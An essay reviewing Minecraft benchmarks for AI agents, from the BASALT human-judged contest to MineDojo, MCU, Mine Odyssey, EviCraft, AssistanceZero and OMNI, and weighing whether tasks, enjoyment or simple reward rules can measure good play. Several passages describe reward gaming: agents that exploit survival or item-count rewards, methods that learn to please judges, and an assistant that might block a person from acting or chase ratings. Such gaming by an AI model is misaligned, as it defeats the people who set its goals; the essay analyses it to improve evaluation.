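The first contest only partly met that expectation. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three teams were well ahead of the rest but so close together that another round of judging might put them in a different order. Judges had called 80% of the comparisons a draw. The organisers repeated the four tasks in 2022 with judges from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online jobs. They asked the judges to justify their choices and filtered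 out poor answers. Draws fell to between 27% and 44%, depending on the task, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which notes that the change of platform may explain the difference.

The scores also have meaning only within the group of agents that the judges compared. Researchers can compare a diamond rate from 2022 with one from 2025 if the conditions match, but they cannot use a BASALT score from 2021 to assess a later agent unless judges compare the two agents. Publishing old videos and evaluations makes this easier, but the comparison still requires new judgements.

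Shah and colleagues also admit in the proposal that judges may overlook things that matter or give too much weight to things that do not. They do not consider this a major problem for a contest, because entrants should aim to please the judges whatever the organisers care about. They add that in real applications the judges' opinions would have to reflect real value.

The proposal understates the importance of this concession. Judges watch a sharper version of the agent's own view, so they see only the places the agent looked at. If an agent never walked round the back of its house, judges would not see that a wall was missing there, and a method that learned from their choices might learn to stay at the front. The contest would then reward the kind of mistake its organisers want to prevent, though the mistake would come from human approval rather than a faulty reward function.

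### What four tasks can support

Shah and colleagues expect three benefits from better methods for learning from people, and the contest supports some of them more than others.

The most direct benefit is that AI systems could do tasks that nobody can define precisely. Shah and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good human assistant would point this out, but nobody could list in advance every situation in which to question an instruction. BASALT shows that researchers can set tasks without a formula and still tell strong entries from weak ones. However, none of its tasks involves an instruction that the agent should question, and the contest did not require agents to learn from people's reactions to their attempts. None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, so the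 contest is better evidence about learning from recordings and labelled images than about learning from conversation or correction.

Another hoped-for benefit is better regulation. A law that required AI to be "fair" or "safe" would be hard to follow because developers do not know how to define those words for a machine. Shah and colleagues suggest that a law could instead require developers to train systems to match what a reasonable person would understand by the word. For example, a social media company might have to train its recommendation system to promote posts that people predict would improve a user's wellbeing. Shah told TalkRL that regulators often don't know what to require because they have no alternative to what companies already do, and that a practical method would give them one. Cost was an obstacle, as he guessed that ranking posts with GPT-3, a large language model from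 2020, might take ten million times as much computation as existing systems, but he expected costs to fall.

Success in BASALT would remove one doubt about this plan by showing that a method can learn a vague idea, such as matching the neighbours' style, from what people show or tell it. But no company loses money when an agent builds an attractive house, and the judges have no stake in the village. According to the proposal itself, people may reasonably disagree about a user's wellbeing, and the method could only match a particular person's view of it.

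The most ambitious claim concerns value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people actually have. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe, and Shah and colleagues see learning objectives from people as a natural way to address this. That argument concerns agents capable enough to exploit mistakes in their objectives, but the early BASALT agents struggled with much simpler things. The best 2021 entries found caves far less often than people do, and Milani and colleagues write that the 2022 entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

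This makes failures hard to interpret. An agent that leaves a heap of planks in the village may have learned the wrong idea of a house, or it may have the right idea but lack the skill to build one. We would learn more about alignment from the contest if the agents were better at Minecraft. If an agent built a handsome house but knocked down a villager's wall to make room for it, lack of skill would be a much less likely explanation.

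The contest also requires little generalisation from the agents. Entrants submitted a separate agent for each task and knew all four descriptions before they began, so an agent trained to make waterfalls never had to build a pen. Shah and colleagues hoped that scoring entrants on all four tasks would favour general training methods, which could produce an agent for a new task from new recordings and feedback. Such methods would be useful, but each new task would still need its own agent. They describe the contest as a first step towards agents that can follow arbitrary instructions on public servers. Such agents would have to take on tasks that their designers had not chosen in advance.

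## The case for testing many different tasks

Four tasks are too few to test an agent that is meant to follow arbitrary instructions. Some researchers have therefore collected hundreds or thousands of Minecraft tasks and rate an agent by its performance across all of them.

One argument for testing many tasks is that no single task defines skill at Minecraft, and researchers who use a broad test don't have to choose one.

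Specialising is also much harder when there are many tasks. In the 2021 Diamond competition, the two best teams in the open track succeeded with a reward and a set of actions designed for one goal, or with behaviour written by hand. Few teams could repeat that work for 1,000 goals, and an agent that mastered one goal and failed at the rest would average 0.1%. A high average is therefore decent evidence that an agent has skills that transfer between tasks, although a developer with enough money could still train on every task on the list.

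If the tasks are a fair sample of what players do, the agent's average score also estimates how well it would do at another activity drawn from the same pool. The reliability of that estimate depends on where the tasks came from.

### MineDojo's 3,141 tasks

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *MINEDOJO* that agents trained from scratch in small, isolated worlds become specialists that fail outside a narrow set of tasks. Their software, MineDojo, has 3,141 tasks, each with an instruction in English. MineRL tailored the agent's observations and actions to each task, but MineDojo uses the same ones for every task, so a single agent can attempt them all. MineDojo also adds the Nether and the End to the ordinary world that MineRL supported.

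About half of the tasks, 1,581, are *programmatic*, meaning a program can check them. Each consists of a goal, the starting conditions and a function that reads the current game state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Some also come with written hints or a reward function. The programmatic tasks fall into four categories: surviving for a set number of days, harvesting or making materials, working up through the hierarchy of tools, and combat.

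The researchers generated these 1,581 tasks from templates. One task is to hunt a sheep on a plain with iron armour, a diamond sword and a shield, and changing the animal, terrain or equipment produces another. The tasks therefore cover fewer than 1,581 different activities. Still, the whole MineRL Diamond competition corresponds to just one of these tasks.

The other 1,560 tasks are *creative* and have no programmed check. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them, including "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". They took 1,042 from tutorial videos on YouTube, such as making an automated mining machine. They got the remaining 302 by showing GPT-3 some examples, asking for more and removing the duplicates.

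Two thirds of the creative tasks come from things players had already chosen to show one another in tutorials. These are probably a better sample of what people do in Minecraft than a few researchers could invent, though players are more likely to make tutorials about projects that need explaining and look good on video.

Fan and colleagues tested their own agents on only 12 tasks, using a reward learned from videos. One version of the agent successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of episodes but a sheep in only 8.1%. With hand-written rewards, the rates were 48.3% and 41.9%, so the gap may come more from the learned reward than from differences between the animals. Results also varied a lot between training runs. Still, a hunting test that used only cows would have badly overestimated that agent's ability to hunt.

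For researchers starting out, Fan and colleagues selected 64 tasks and recommended 100 attempts at each, or 6,400 in total. The full list would take 314,100 attempts at that rate, so in practice researchers have to choose between testing more tasks and making more attempts at each.

### Building tasks from smaller ones

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, found several faults in MineDojo's task list. Two entries both require a portal to the Nether, and only the programmatic tasks come ready to run. They considered other entries, such as designing a transport system for a city, extremely hard even for people.

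The Minecraft Universe (MCU) benchmark starts from 3,452 *atomic tasks*, each of which specifies a goal, such as mining stone, but not the tools or the place. The researchers took some from earlier benchmarks and others from the Minecraft Wiki, mainly its page on the game's built-in achievements. They also used the game's data to create a crafting task for any item players can craft and similar tasks for things they can mine or eat. Experienced players, including members of a university Minecraft club, brainstormed more with the help of language models.

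The language model GPT-4o turns a goal into a test by writing the starting conditions, such as the landscape, the weather, nearby animals and the agent's inventory. It then checks them, and the software runs them in the game to catch errors. For mining diamonds, the model supplies an iron pickaxe and places the ore in the world, so the agent skips almost everything that made the Diamond competition difficult.

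Each task has a simple and a hard mode. In the simple version of sleeping in a bed, the bed stands directly in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, the agent and the bed are inside a house with other furniture.

MCU also joins tasks with AND or OR, or removes the starting tools, as in "craft a stone pickaxe from scratch". The 3,452 atomic tasks form almost six million pairs, so nobody could prepare for each pair separately. But most pairs are arbitrary, such as the paper's example of finding a melon and mining a lodestone, which few players would set out to do together.

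Joining tasks does not always make them harder. If an agent succeeds at two tasks with probabilities *p* and *q*, and success at one does not affect the other, then

$$P(\text{both}) = pq, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = p + q - pq$$

If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and success on one task is independent of success on the other, the agent completes the AND task 25% of the time and the OR task 75% of the time. In Minecraft, the two successes are rarely independent, because a pickaxe made for one task is often useful in the other.

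### How scores change when tasks change

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents that use a keyboard and mouse. Two were versions of VPT, one trained only by imitation and the other trained further to obtain diamonds. The other two were STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, and GROOT, which imitates a video of the task. An automatic judge rated each attempt's progress from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 is not a 50% success rate.

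The VPT results give the best support for testing many tasks, because the diamond score alone would not have shown what the agent got worse at. Diamond training raised the score for making a crafting table from scratch from 0.30 to 0.90. But it lowered the scores for finding a forest from 0.87 to 0.55, for fighting zombies from 0.50 to 0.30, and even for mining diamond ore from 0.30 to 0.15. One possible reason for the last drop is that the agent had learned to begin each episode by looking for wood, and had not learned what to do when it started with a pickaxe near the ore.

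Neither version of VPT can receive instructions, so their scores depended partly on whether their usual behaviour happened to suit the task. The two versions can still be compared with each other. On a standard set of 100 tasks in hard mode, STEVE-1, which received an instruction for every task, averaged 23.1% progress, while the imitation-trained VPT, which received none, averaged 23.0%. The small difference may mean that STEVE-1 made little use of its instructions, or that the judge gave credit for ordinary play.

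Combining tasks lowered most agents' average scores in *MCU*. The averages given here are recalculated from the paper's individual task scores, because several of its printed averages do not match them. GROOT averaged 0.51 on 30 atomic tasks and 0.38 on five combined ones, STEVE-1 fell from 0.44 to 0.32, and the imitation-trained VPT fell from 0.38 to 0.19. The diamond-trained VPT barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34, but two of the five combined tasks were making a crafting table and mining a diamond from scratch, which it had been trained to do.

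Changing the surroundings also lowered GROOT's average score across six tasks, from 0.50 in simple mode to 0.36 in hard mode. Its score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and in hard mode it sometimes used a chest instead or walked out of the house. Its score for mining iron rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, but with only ten attempts per mode this could be chance.

A separate experiment shows how much variety an agent may need in training. Zheng and colleagues trained agents to hunt sheep, giving each between 100 and 10 million starting situations that varied in equipment, landscape and distance to the sheep. Agents trained on few situations did much worse in new ones, and the gap closed only at about 10 million. Even then, the agents never learned to look around when the sheep started behind them.

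### Mine Odyssey

The agents in MCU date from 2022 to 2025. Two benchmarks from 2026, *Mine Odyssey* and EviCraft, test recent language models.

In *Mine Odyssey*, an agent has to visit between 2 and 12 named places in a set order. The maps include the White House, Buckingham Palace, the Titanic and a district of Cape Town, all built by a volunteer project that recreates the real world in Minecraft. The agent has to find entrances, open doors and climb stairs and ladders. A separate program checks its position once a second.

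The agent works from a command line, where it can run single movements or write scripts that combine them. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out how to climb one turn of a stairwell in the Plaza Hotel, then wrote a loop to climb three more. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so the agent can take a new screenshot mid-movement and stop if something is in the way. It has at most 500 steps and six hours per task.

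Cao and colleagues tested eight models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed.

| Model | 125 outdoor tasks | 55 indoor tasks | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.2 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.4 | 32.7 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.2 | 27.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.0 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.4 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
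| Grok 4.6 | 20.8 | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 19.2 | 7.3 | 15.6 |

The researchers walked the routes themselves to make sure they were possible, but they give no success rate for people under the same limits, so we can't tell whether an ordinary player would do better or worse than 85.6%.

Weaker models often got stuck in one area. In the White House, DeepSeek spent 142.7 minutes going back through the same few rooms because a passage was blocked, while Astra found a way round in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when the route was drawn on the ground. Rain lowered it by 3.9 points and darkness by 1.7, or only seven and three tasks out of 180.

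*Mine Odyssey* covers a wide range of places but only one kind of activity, navigation. The agent cannot break or place blocks, and there are no monsters. A high score is good evidence that a model can find its way around unfamiliar buildings, but little evidence about its ability to farm, fight or build.

### EviCraft

EviCraft compares standard tools with restricted ones, which cannot detect hidden ore, on two tasks. In Survival, an agent has an hour to try to open a portal to the End. Its score is the value of the highest milestone it reaches, and these values range from 10 points for a log to 300 for the portal, with a diamond worth 150. In Discovery, the agent has two hours to collect as many different types of item as possible, in any order.

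Yi and colleagues tested six models, with these average scores:

| Model | Survival points, restricted tools | Survival points, standard tools | Discovery items, restricted tools | Discovery items, standard tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
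| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

With restricted tools, the three Flash models performed almost equally in Survival, but DeepSeek collected 72% more types of item than GLM in Discovery. A test with only the Survival task would not have shown this difference.

The only human comparison covers one stage of Survival, in which the player starts in a cave with an iron pickaxe and has 15 minutes to make a diamond one. Thirty volunteers made one attempt each, using the same commands and information as an agent with restricted tools, and 22 succeeded. DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts with the restricted tools and in all 30 with the standard tools. None of the volunteers had practised with the interface, so people who knew it might do better.

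Yi and colleagues also split Survival into 11 stages and gave DeepSeek the items it needed to start each one. In the five stages where it did not have to find anything hidden, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with restricted tools. In five others, where it had to find iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in only 41 of 150.

A shorter task was not always easier, however. DeepSeek made an iron pickaxe in only half of its attempts at that stage alone, but in 92% of its full Survival runs. The separate stage lasted ten minutes and ended if the agent died, whereas a full run left enough time to die and try again. Multiplying the success rates for small tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict success at a long one.

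### How the choice of tasks changes the average

An average over tasks depends on how many of each kind the designer included. MCU's scores provide a simple example. GROOT averaged 0.674 on five mining tasks and 0.480 on five crafting tasks, while STEVE-1 averaged 0.540 and 0.570. If a fraction *m* of the suite is mining and the rest is crafting, an agent's overall average is

$$\text{average} = m \times \text{mining score} + (1 - m) \times \text{crafting score}$$

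Suppose a designer expands the suite to 20 tasks, and the new ones are as hard as the old.

| Tasks in the suite | GROOT | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mining, 5 crafting | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 10 mining, 10 crafting | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 5 mining, 15 crafting | 0.53 | 0.56 |

GROOT comes first when mining makes up more than about 40% of the suite, and STEVE-1 comes first when it makes up less, so the ranking depends on the mix of tasks the designer chooses. Adding more tasks in the same proportions does not solve this problem.

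In *Mine Odyssey*, Gemini ranked above DeepSeek overall, although DeepSeek did slightly better outdoors. DeepSeek would have ranked higher if fewer than about 14% of the tasks had been indoors, instead of 31%.

Researchers can set these proportions unintentionally through the way they collect tasks. In a suite with one task for each craftable item, the weight given to crafting depends on how many recipes the game has. Discovery counts oak planks and birch planks as different items, and nearly all of the difference between the Flash models came from items made from surface materials such as wood and stone. Yi and colleagues report that merging the variants left their conclusions unchanged, but a player who made every kind of stair and slab would still score well without finding anything rare.

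A suite limited to tasks that a program can check would also have made STEVE-1 look considerably more capable. On MCU's standard set, it averaged 38.4% progress on programmatic tasks and 22.6% on creative ones.

Defenders of broad tests can answer that researchers should report each category separately, and the recent benchmarks do this to some extent. Cao and colleagues separate indoor from outdoor tasks. Yi and colleagues chose their point values themselves, so they also report how often agents reach each milestone. Separate results also show when the proportion of tasks in each category does not affect the ranking. Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 both indoors and outdoors, so it would rank higher with any mix of the two.

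Scoring by category helps, but each category's score still depends on the mix of tasks in it. GROOT's lead in mining came mostly from diamond and iron ore, while STEVE-1 did better at digging dirt and grass. A mining category with more soft blocks could have put STEVE-1 ahead. Publishing the score for every task, as Zheng and colleagues did for their 35, lets readers apply their own weights. However many tasks are tested, readers still have to decide how much digging dirt should count compared with finding diamonds.

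A list is also limited to activities someone has already thought of. Zheng and colleagues keep adding to theirs, but a list written before 2011 would have left out Skyblock.

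## The case for testing new activities that people enjoy

Players will eventually invent another new activity, as they did with Skyblock, and an agent that has practised every task on a list may be unable to play it. One response is to test agents on new activities, and to count an activity as worthwhile if people enjoy it.

### Why enjoyment could be the criterion

Minecraft players choose their own goals, which is partly why Shah and colleagues picked the game for BASALT, and they keep inventing new activities. Skyblock, for example, would have been a fair test of wide generalisation for an agent trained before the activity existed.

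But new activities are easy to produce. An agent could dig up 37 blocks of dirt, walk backwards to the nearest lake and throw in a carrot, and it would probably be the first player to do so. Skyblock, in which players live on a floating island with one tree, is also arbitrary, but people enjoy it. Enjoyment could therefore separate activities worth learning from pointless ones. This step is a reconstruction of the argument, and it needs more defence than the facts about players. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) also addresses the problem of pointless tasks, but it selects tasks by how interesting they are rather than by how much people enjoy them.

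Finally, someone has to be able to judge enjoyment. Players can say whether they had fun, and spectators can say whether a game looked fun. BASALT's judges could choose the better of two attempts from videos, at least when the attempts differed enough. It is a reasonable assumption that people could judge fun in the same way.

### Fun on a shared server

Under one proposal, researchers would train an agent only on objective goals, such as killing the dragon, filling a chest with gold or gathering 100 villagers in one place. These goals take a lot of skill, but an agent can reach them without knowing what people like. The researchers would then put the agent on a server with human players and see whether they still enjoyed the game.

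Suppose a player asks the agent for wood, and it chops down the player's tree house to get it. Another player asks for protection, and the agent walls them in. A program that checked for wood in the inventory, or for the second player's survival, would count both as successes, but the players probably wouldn't. Most people would know to leave the tree house alone even if they had never played Minecraft, and the proposal is to test whether an agent would too.

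For this reason, the agent would get no feedback during its Minecraft training about whether a waterfall is pretty or other players are having fun. It could still have learned about people from other training, for example from human ratings of a chatbot's answers. If researchers also trained it on examples of good and bad behaviour on Minecraft servers, a good result might only show that it had learned those examples. BASALT's recordings, by contrast, show people doing the same tasks that judges will assess.

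One objection is that people have to tell the agent what they want, and it may need some Minecraft-specific training to understand them. An agent that has only learned to connect screen images with key presses cannot do much with the words "keep me safe". As with BASALT's failed houses, a failure could also come from lack of skill. An agent that chops down a tree house may not have recognised the planks as a house.

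The objection was stronger when agents could barely follow instructions. In 2026 the Gemini agents killed the dragon when given that goal in words, so researchers may now be able to skip most of the special training, although such models have probably read a lot about Minecraft. Where an agent still needs training, it could learn to recognise a tree house without learning whether to cut it down for wood. Researchers could check that it recognises the tree house by asking it to point it out before anyone asks it for wood.

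The agent's controls could also be the cause. A person who had to collect wood with a command like mineBlock might also destroy the tree house, so a fair study would include people using the agent's controls.

Minecraft is also a game, and friends sometimes enjoy wrecking each other's things. A language model may know this and behave worse on a server than it would at work. If everyone laughs when the agent blows up the tree house, it has done something people enjoy, but this doesn't show that it would be careful with their files.

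Simple rules would avoid some of these accidents without showing that the agent understood anything. For example, a program could keep an agent inside a boundary by blocking any move that would cross it. A more ambitious idea is to train the agent to keep as many choices open to the other players as possible. Such an agent would have a reason to leave the tree house standing. But it might also hand everyone a chest of diamonds, which would give them more choices but spoil the fun of looking for diamonds.

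The tests so far only require the agent to avoid ruining what people already do. Inventing new activities that people enjoy is a different test. An agent might design an adventure with riddles that players love, but still chop down a tree house while building the set. An agent could also be a considerate companion without ever having an original idea. Researchers should therefore report the two results separately.

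We would probably learn more from a bad result on the server than from a good one. If an agent trained on human feedback wrecks people's projects in a game as familiar as Minecraft, we have little reason to trust it in a less familiar setting. After a good result, we would still not know whether the agent had worked out what people wanted or had read about it.

### Helping with someone else's project

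Shah and colleagues have a similar long-term aim for BASALT. Agents would follow instructions on public servers, work out what large project people are building there and help with it, while respecting the server's norms and customs. For example, taking a plank from another player's chest might be normal on one server but considered theft on another. BASALT's village house task tests little of this, because the villagers are computer-controlled and the result affects no human players.

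In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that infers from one person's actions what that person is building. They used an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal. Here the goal is a house, which the person sees as a transparent blueprint over the landscape. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

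The pair gains a point for every correct change to a block and loses one for every mistake. If the assistant thinks a particular block belongs in an empty space with probability *p*, the expected reward for placing it there is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

A block that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.8 points on average, and one that is 30% likely to be right loses 0.4. To maximise its immediate reward, the assistant should place a block when it is more than 50% sure. Otherwise it should wait or work on something more predictable, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

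A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each space, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of moves before it acts. The method extends AlphaZero, which used a similar kind of search to learn chess and Go, where the rules for winning are given. AssistanceZero instead has to estimate its reward from its predictions about the house.

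Training takes far more building sessions than people could provide, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions, half with a human helper. A network that imitated the recordings was too slow, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes when working alone, compared with 80% for people. Combining imitation with planning raised the figure to 75%. Simulated builders that had learned only to maximise the reward finished almost the whole house in that time but predicted human actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated builders.

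With the best simulated person, the finished assistant built about 26% of each house, and the simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245. None of these houses had appeared in the assistant's training.

Sixteen people then tested AssistanceZero in Minecraft. Each was assigned a house to build five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated human helpers, and with an experienced player, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which assistant was which.

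Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the experienced player. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

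This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a goal it has never seen from what a person does, but weaker evidence about playing together. The researchers assigned the houses, so participants were not pursuing their own projects, and every goal was a small house like those in training. The assistant did not have to adapt to anyone changing their mind halfway through, for example by deciding to turn the house into a parkour course.

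An assistant may also help with a task without making it more enjoyable. Someone who wants shelter before dark would be glad to place fewer blocks, but someone who likes building might feel that the assistant had taken over the part they enjoy most. Laidlaw and colleagues came across an extreme version of this problem when they tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warned that this could encourage it to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

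The method would be hard to apply directly to fun. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the actual goal rather than on a person's approval. In their experiment, that reward comes from the blueprint during training. Fun has no equivalent blueprint, so researchers would have to rely on what players said or did, and an assistant might then learn to win good ratings without making the game more fun.

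### Choosing tasks that seem interesting

AssistanceZero starts with a person who already has a goal, whereas OMNI deals with an agent that has to choose its own tasks from a huge number of possibilities. A common solution is to have the agent practise tasks on which its success rate is changing, because these are neither too easy nor too hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can still waste a lot of time, because an agent that has learned to collect one log can make measurable progress by learning to collect two, then three.

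Their solution is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, by which they roughly mean "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel". The model was trained on a lot of human writing, including people's descriptions of what interests or bores them. It receives a list of what the agent can already do well and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. Labelling a task as boring cuts its practice, relative to interesting tasks, to a thousandth of what it would otherwise be.

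Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and mixed in 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table shows the median results of ten training runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

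| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% |
| By recent progress | 9 | 52% |
| By recent progress and interest | 14 | 78% |

The filter clearly helped, and it worked almost as well as one based on the researchers' own labels. But those labels, rather than players' opinions, determined what counted as interesting. The instructions to the language model also included examples in which repeating a mastered task was boring, so the model did not have to infer this. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition and that an agent learns more when it avoids repeating tasks. It does not show whether anyone would enjoy the 15 tasks. The researchers had also removed hunger and monsters, which some players would consider a large part of the game's appeal.

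Zhang and colleagues went beyond a fixed list of tasks in a simulated kitchen. The language model GPT-4 generated new tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the conditions that a program would check. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate of at least 60%. With random tasks, it learned two if it focused on those where it was making progress, and none otherwise. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so part of GPT-4's advantage came from generating tasks the agent could do.

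*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that invents tasks and checks each one. A language model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and decides whether it is interesting, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. A system like this could supply a Minecraft test with activities that nobody had listed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to go wrong once a system optimises for its ratings. For example, a task generator might learn to describe dull chores in exciting words. They propose correcting the model with further human judgements as often as necessary. Those judgements could in principle be about fun, but researchers would have to ask about it explicitly.

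### Interesting, enjoyable and beneficial

An activity can be interesting in OMNI's sense without being enjoyable. Mining obsidian might teach an agent a useful new skill even if human players find it slow and tedious. People may also enjoy activities that a novelty filter would reject, such as building their twentieth cottage or spending an evening fishing with friends.

Enjoyable activities are not always beneficial. A player can enjoy a game until three in the morning and regret it at work the next day. Shah and colleagues see a similar problem in recommendation systems, where complaints about harm have continued despite companies' attempts to promote users' wellbeing. The researchers think this suggests that nobody knows how to optimise for wellbeing. An agent trained to maximise hours played could have the same problem.

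Enjoyment is still the best measure for this test. Most people play Minecraft for fun, and players can report whether they are having fun more easily than they can predict what will be good for them. But developers should not present a high enjoyment score as proof that their agent benefits people.

### What a study would have to measure

A study of enjoyment would need a comparison, because people who rate an evening with an agent at four out of five may simply like Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues' design is a good starting point, since the same people played alone, with different assistants and with a skilled person. But building the same house five times would become dull, so a study of fun should vary the activity. Players on a shared server also affect one another's enjoyment, so researchers would have to assign whole groups at random to play with or without the agent.

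This would take more than 16 people. Suppose players' ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. A study would then need about 63 people in each of two separate sets of players to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the sets at the usual 5% significance level. A study of groups would need more people, because friends who play together tend to have similar experiences.

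Ratings should not be the only measure, because participants may give high ones out of politeness or excitement about playing with an AI for the first time. A better sign would be whether they chose the server with the agent again after a month, when they could just as easily play without it. Paying participants could make that choice less informative. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card, which is reasonable for a study of building but here would give people a reason to stay in a game they disliked.

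The researchers would also have to ask everyone on the server, because the player who requested wood may be delighted with it while the owner of the tree house it came from discovers the damage the next morning. Averaging their responses could hide the owner's complaint, and players may also disagree about much subtler things. Spectators and recordings can reveal damage that players missed, but someone watching a short video would not feel how long a parkour player had to wait for the agent to catch up.

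If the agent invents an activity, some groups should play it without the agent. Otherwise nobody could tell whether players enjoyed the activity or the agent's company. Other groups could play activities invented by people, without players knowing whether a person or the agent had invented each one. If players liked the agent's activities about as much as those invented by people, and kept returning to them, this would be strong evidence that the agent could invent activities people enjoy. To learn whether an agent can take up a new activity, researchers would need to let people invent one after the agent's training had ended, then see whether the other players wanted the agent to join in again.

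## Can "better at the game" be written down as a rule?

A proper study of enjoyment would take months and a lot of players. A written rule for playing well would take much less work, and reinforcement learning could use it as a reward function. The obvious candidates all measure something good players tend to have, such as a long life or a full chest. One way to test them is to look for play that would score highly but that most players would call poor.

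### Five simple rules

Survival time is easy to measure, but a player can score well on it by doing almost nothing. A player could dig a hole on the first afternoon, cover the top and stand in it for a week, because monsters can't get in and standing still uses almost no food. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from training agents to find diamond ore underground, where lava often kills careless players. One agent, rewarded only for finding ore, died in just 1.5% of attempts, but it often got stuck looking upwards, moved 16.8 blocks on average and found ore in 0.5% of attempts. The team's best agent found ore in 45.2% of attempts and also died in 45.2%, so a ranking by survival would put it far behind the stuck agent.

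Counting items has a similar problem, because dirt is an item and a player can collect thousands of blocks of it by digging up a field. Where flowing water meets lava, the game makes a new block of stone each time the player mines the last one, so the player can stand in one spot, hold down a button and collect stone all day.

A designer could give rare items more points. One team tried this when it retrained VPT's diamond-hunting agent. Common items such as wood and dirt earned 1 point, coal and iron ore earned 5, and rarer materials earned 25. The team gave no reward for eating or building a shelter, hoping the agent would learn to stay alive so it could collect more. The agent gathered both common and rare materials, but it never learned to protect itself and kept dying from hunger or at night. More training might have fixed this, since a dead player collects nothing. Even so, the points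 alone would rank a player who died every night above a careful one who gathered less.

Defeating the dragon is the closest thing Minecraft has to winning, so one possible rule is to count players as successful if they do it. However, *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) points out that many players would rather build houses or settlements. The rule would count all of them as failures. It would also count any victory as a success, however it was achieved. The Gemini agents died 605 times before they killed the dragon on Easy difficulty, and most players would not call a person who did that skilled. On a shared server, someone could also get full marks by killing the dragon the night before everyone had planned to fight it together.

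Speed can only be measured on a defined task, and on many tasks the fastest attempt is a careless one. For example, the quickest house to build is a dirt box. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), the team that won BASALT in 2021 asked judges to compare its agent with human players on both speed and quality. The team turned the answers into ratings, where higher is better. On the animal pen task, the agent and the human players nearly tied on speed, at 29.9 and 28.6, but the human players scored higher on quality, at 33.9 to the agent's 26.5. Human players were much slower than the agent at making waterfalls, partly because they spent longer looking for the best spot.

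The size of a player's buildings is also a poor measure of skill. A solid cube of dirt 50 blocks on each side contains 125,000 blocks but has no room inside to live in.

Combining several measures removes some of these loopholes. In another experiment, the team that retrained VPT's agent gave it 0.0002 points for each step it stayed alive, 2 for each new four-by-four-block patch of land, and 100 for each new type of landscape. The agent lost points when it took damage, and lost 300 when it died. An hour of survival was worth only 14.4 points, about as much as seven new patches, so hiding in a hole was no longer a good strategy. The team reports that the agent learned to explore while avoiding monsters, drowning and falls, although the team did not evaluate it exhaustively.

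As a definition of better play, though, this reward weighs activities in a way that few players would accept. Someone who wandered across 200 new patches would earn 400 points, while someone who spent the evening building a beautiful house would earn almost nothing. The designer could add points for the house, but would then need a rule for judging houses.

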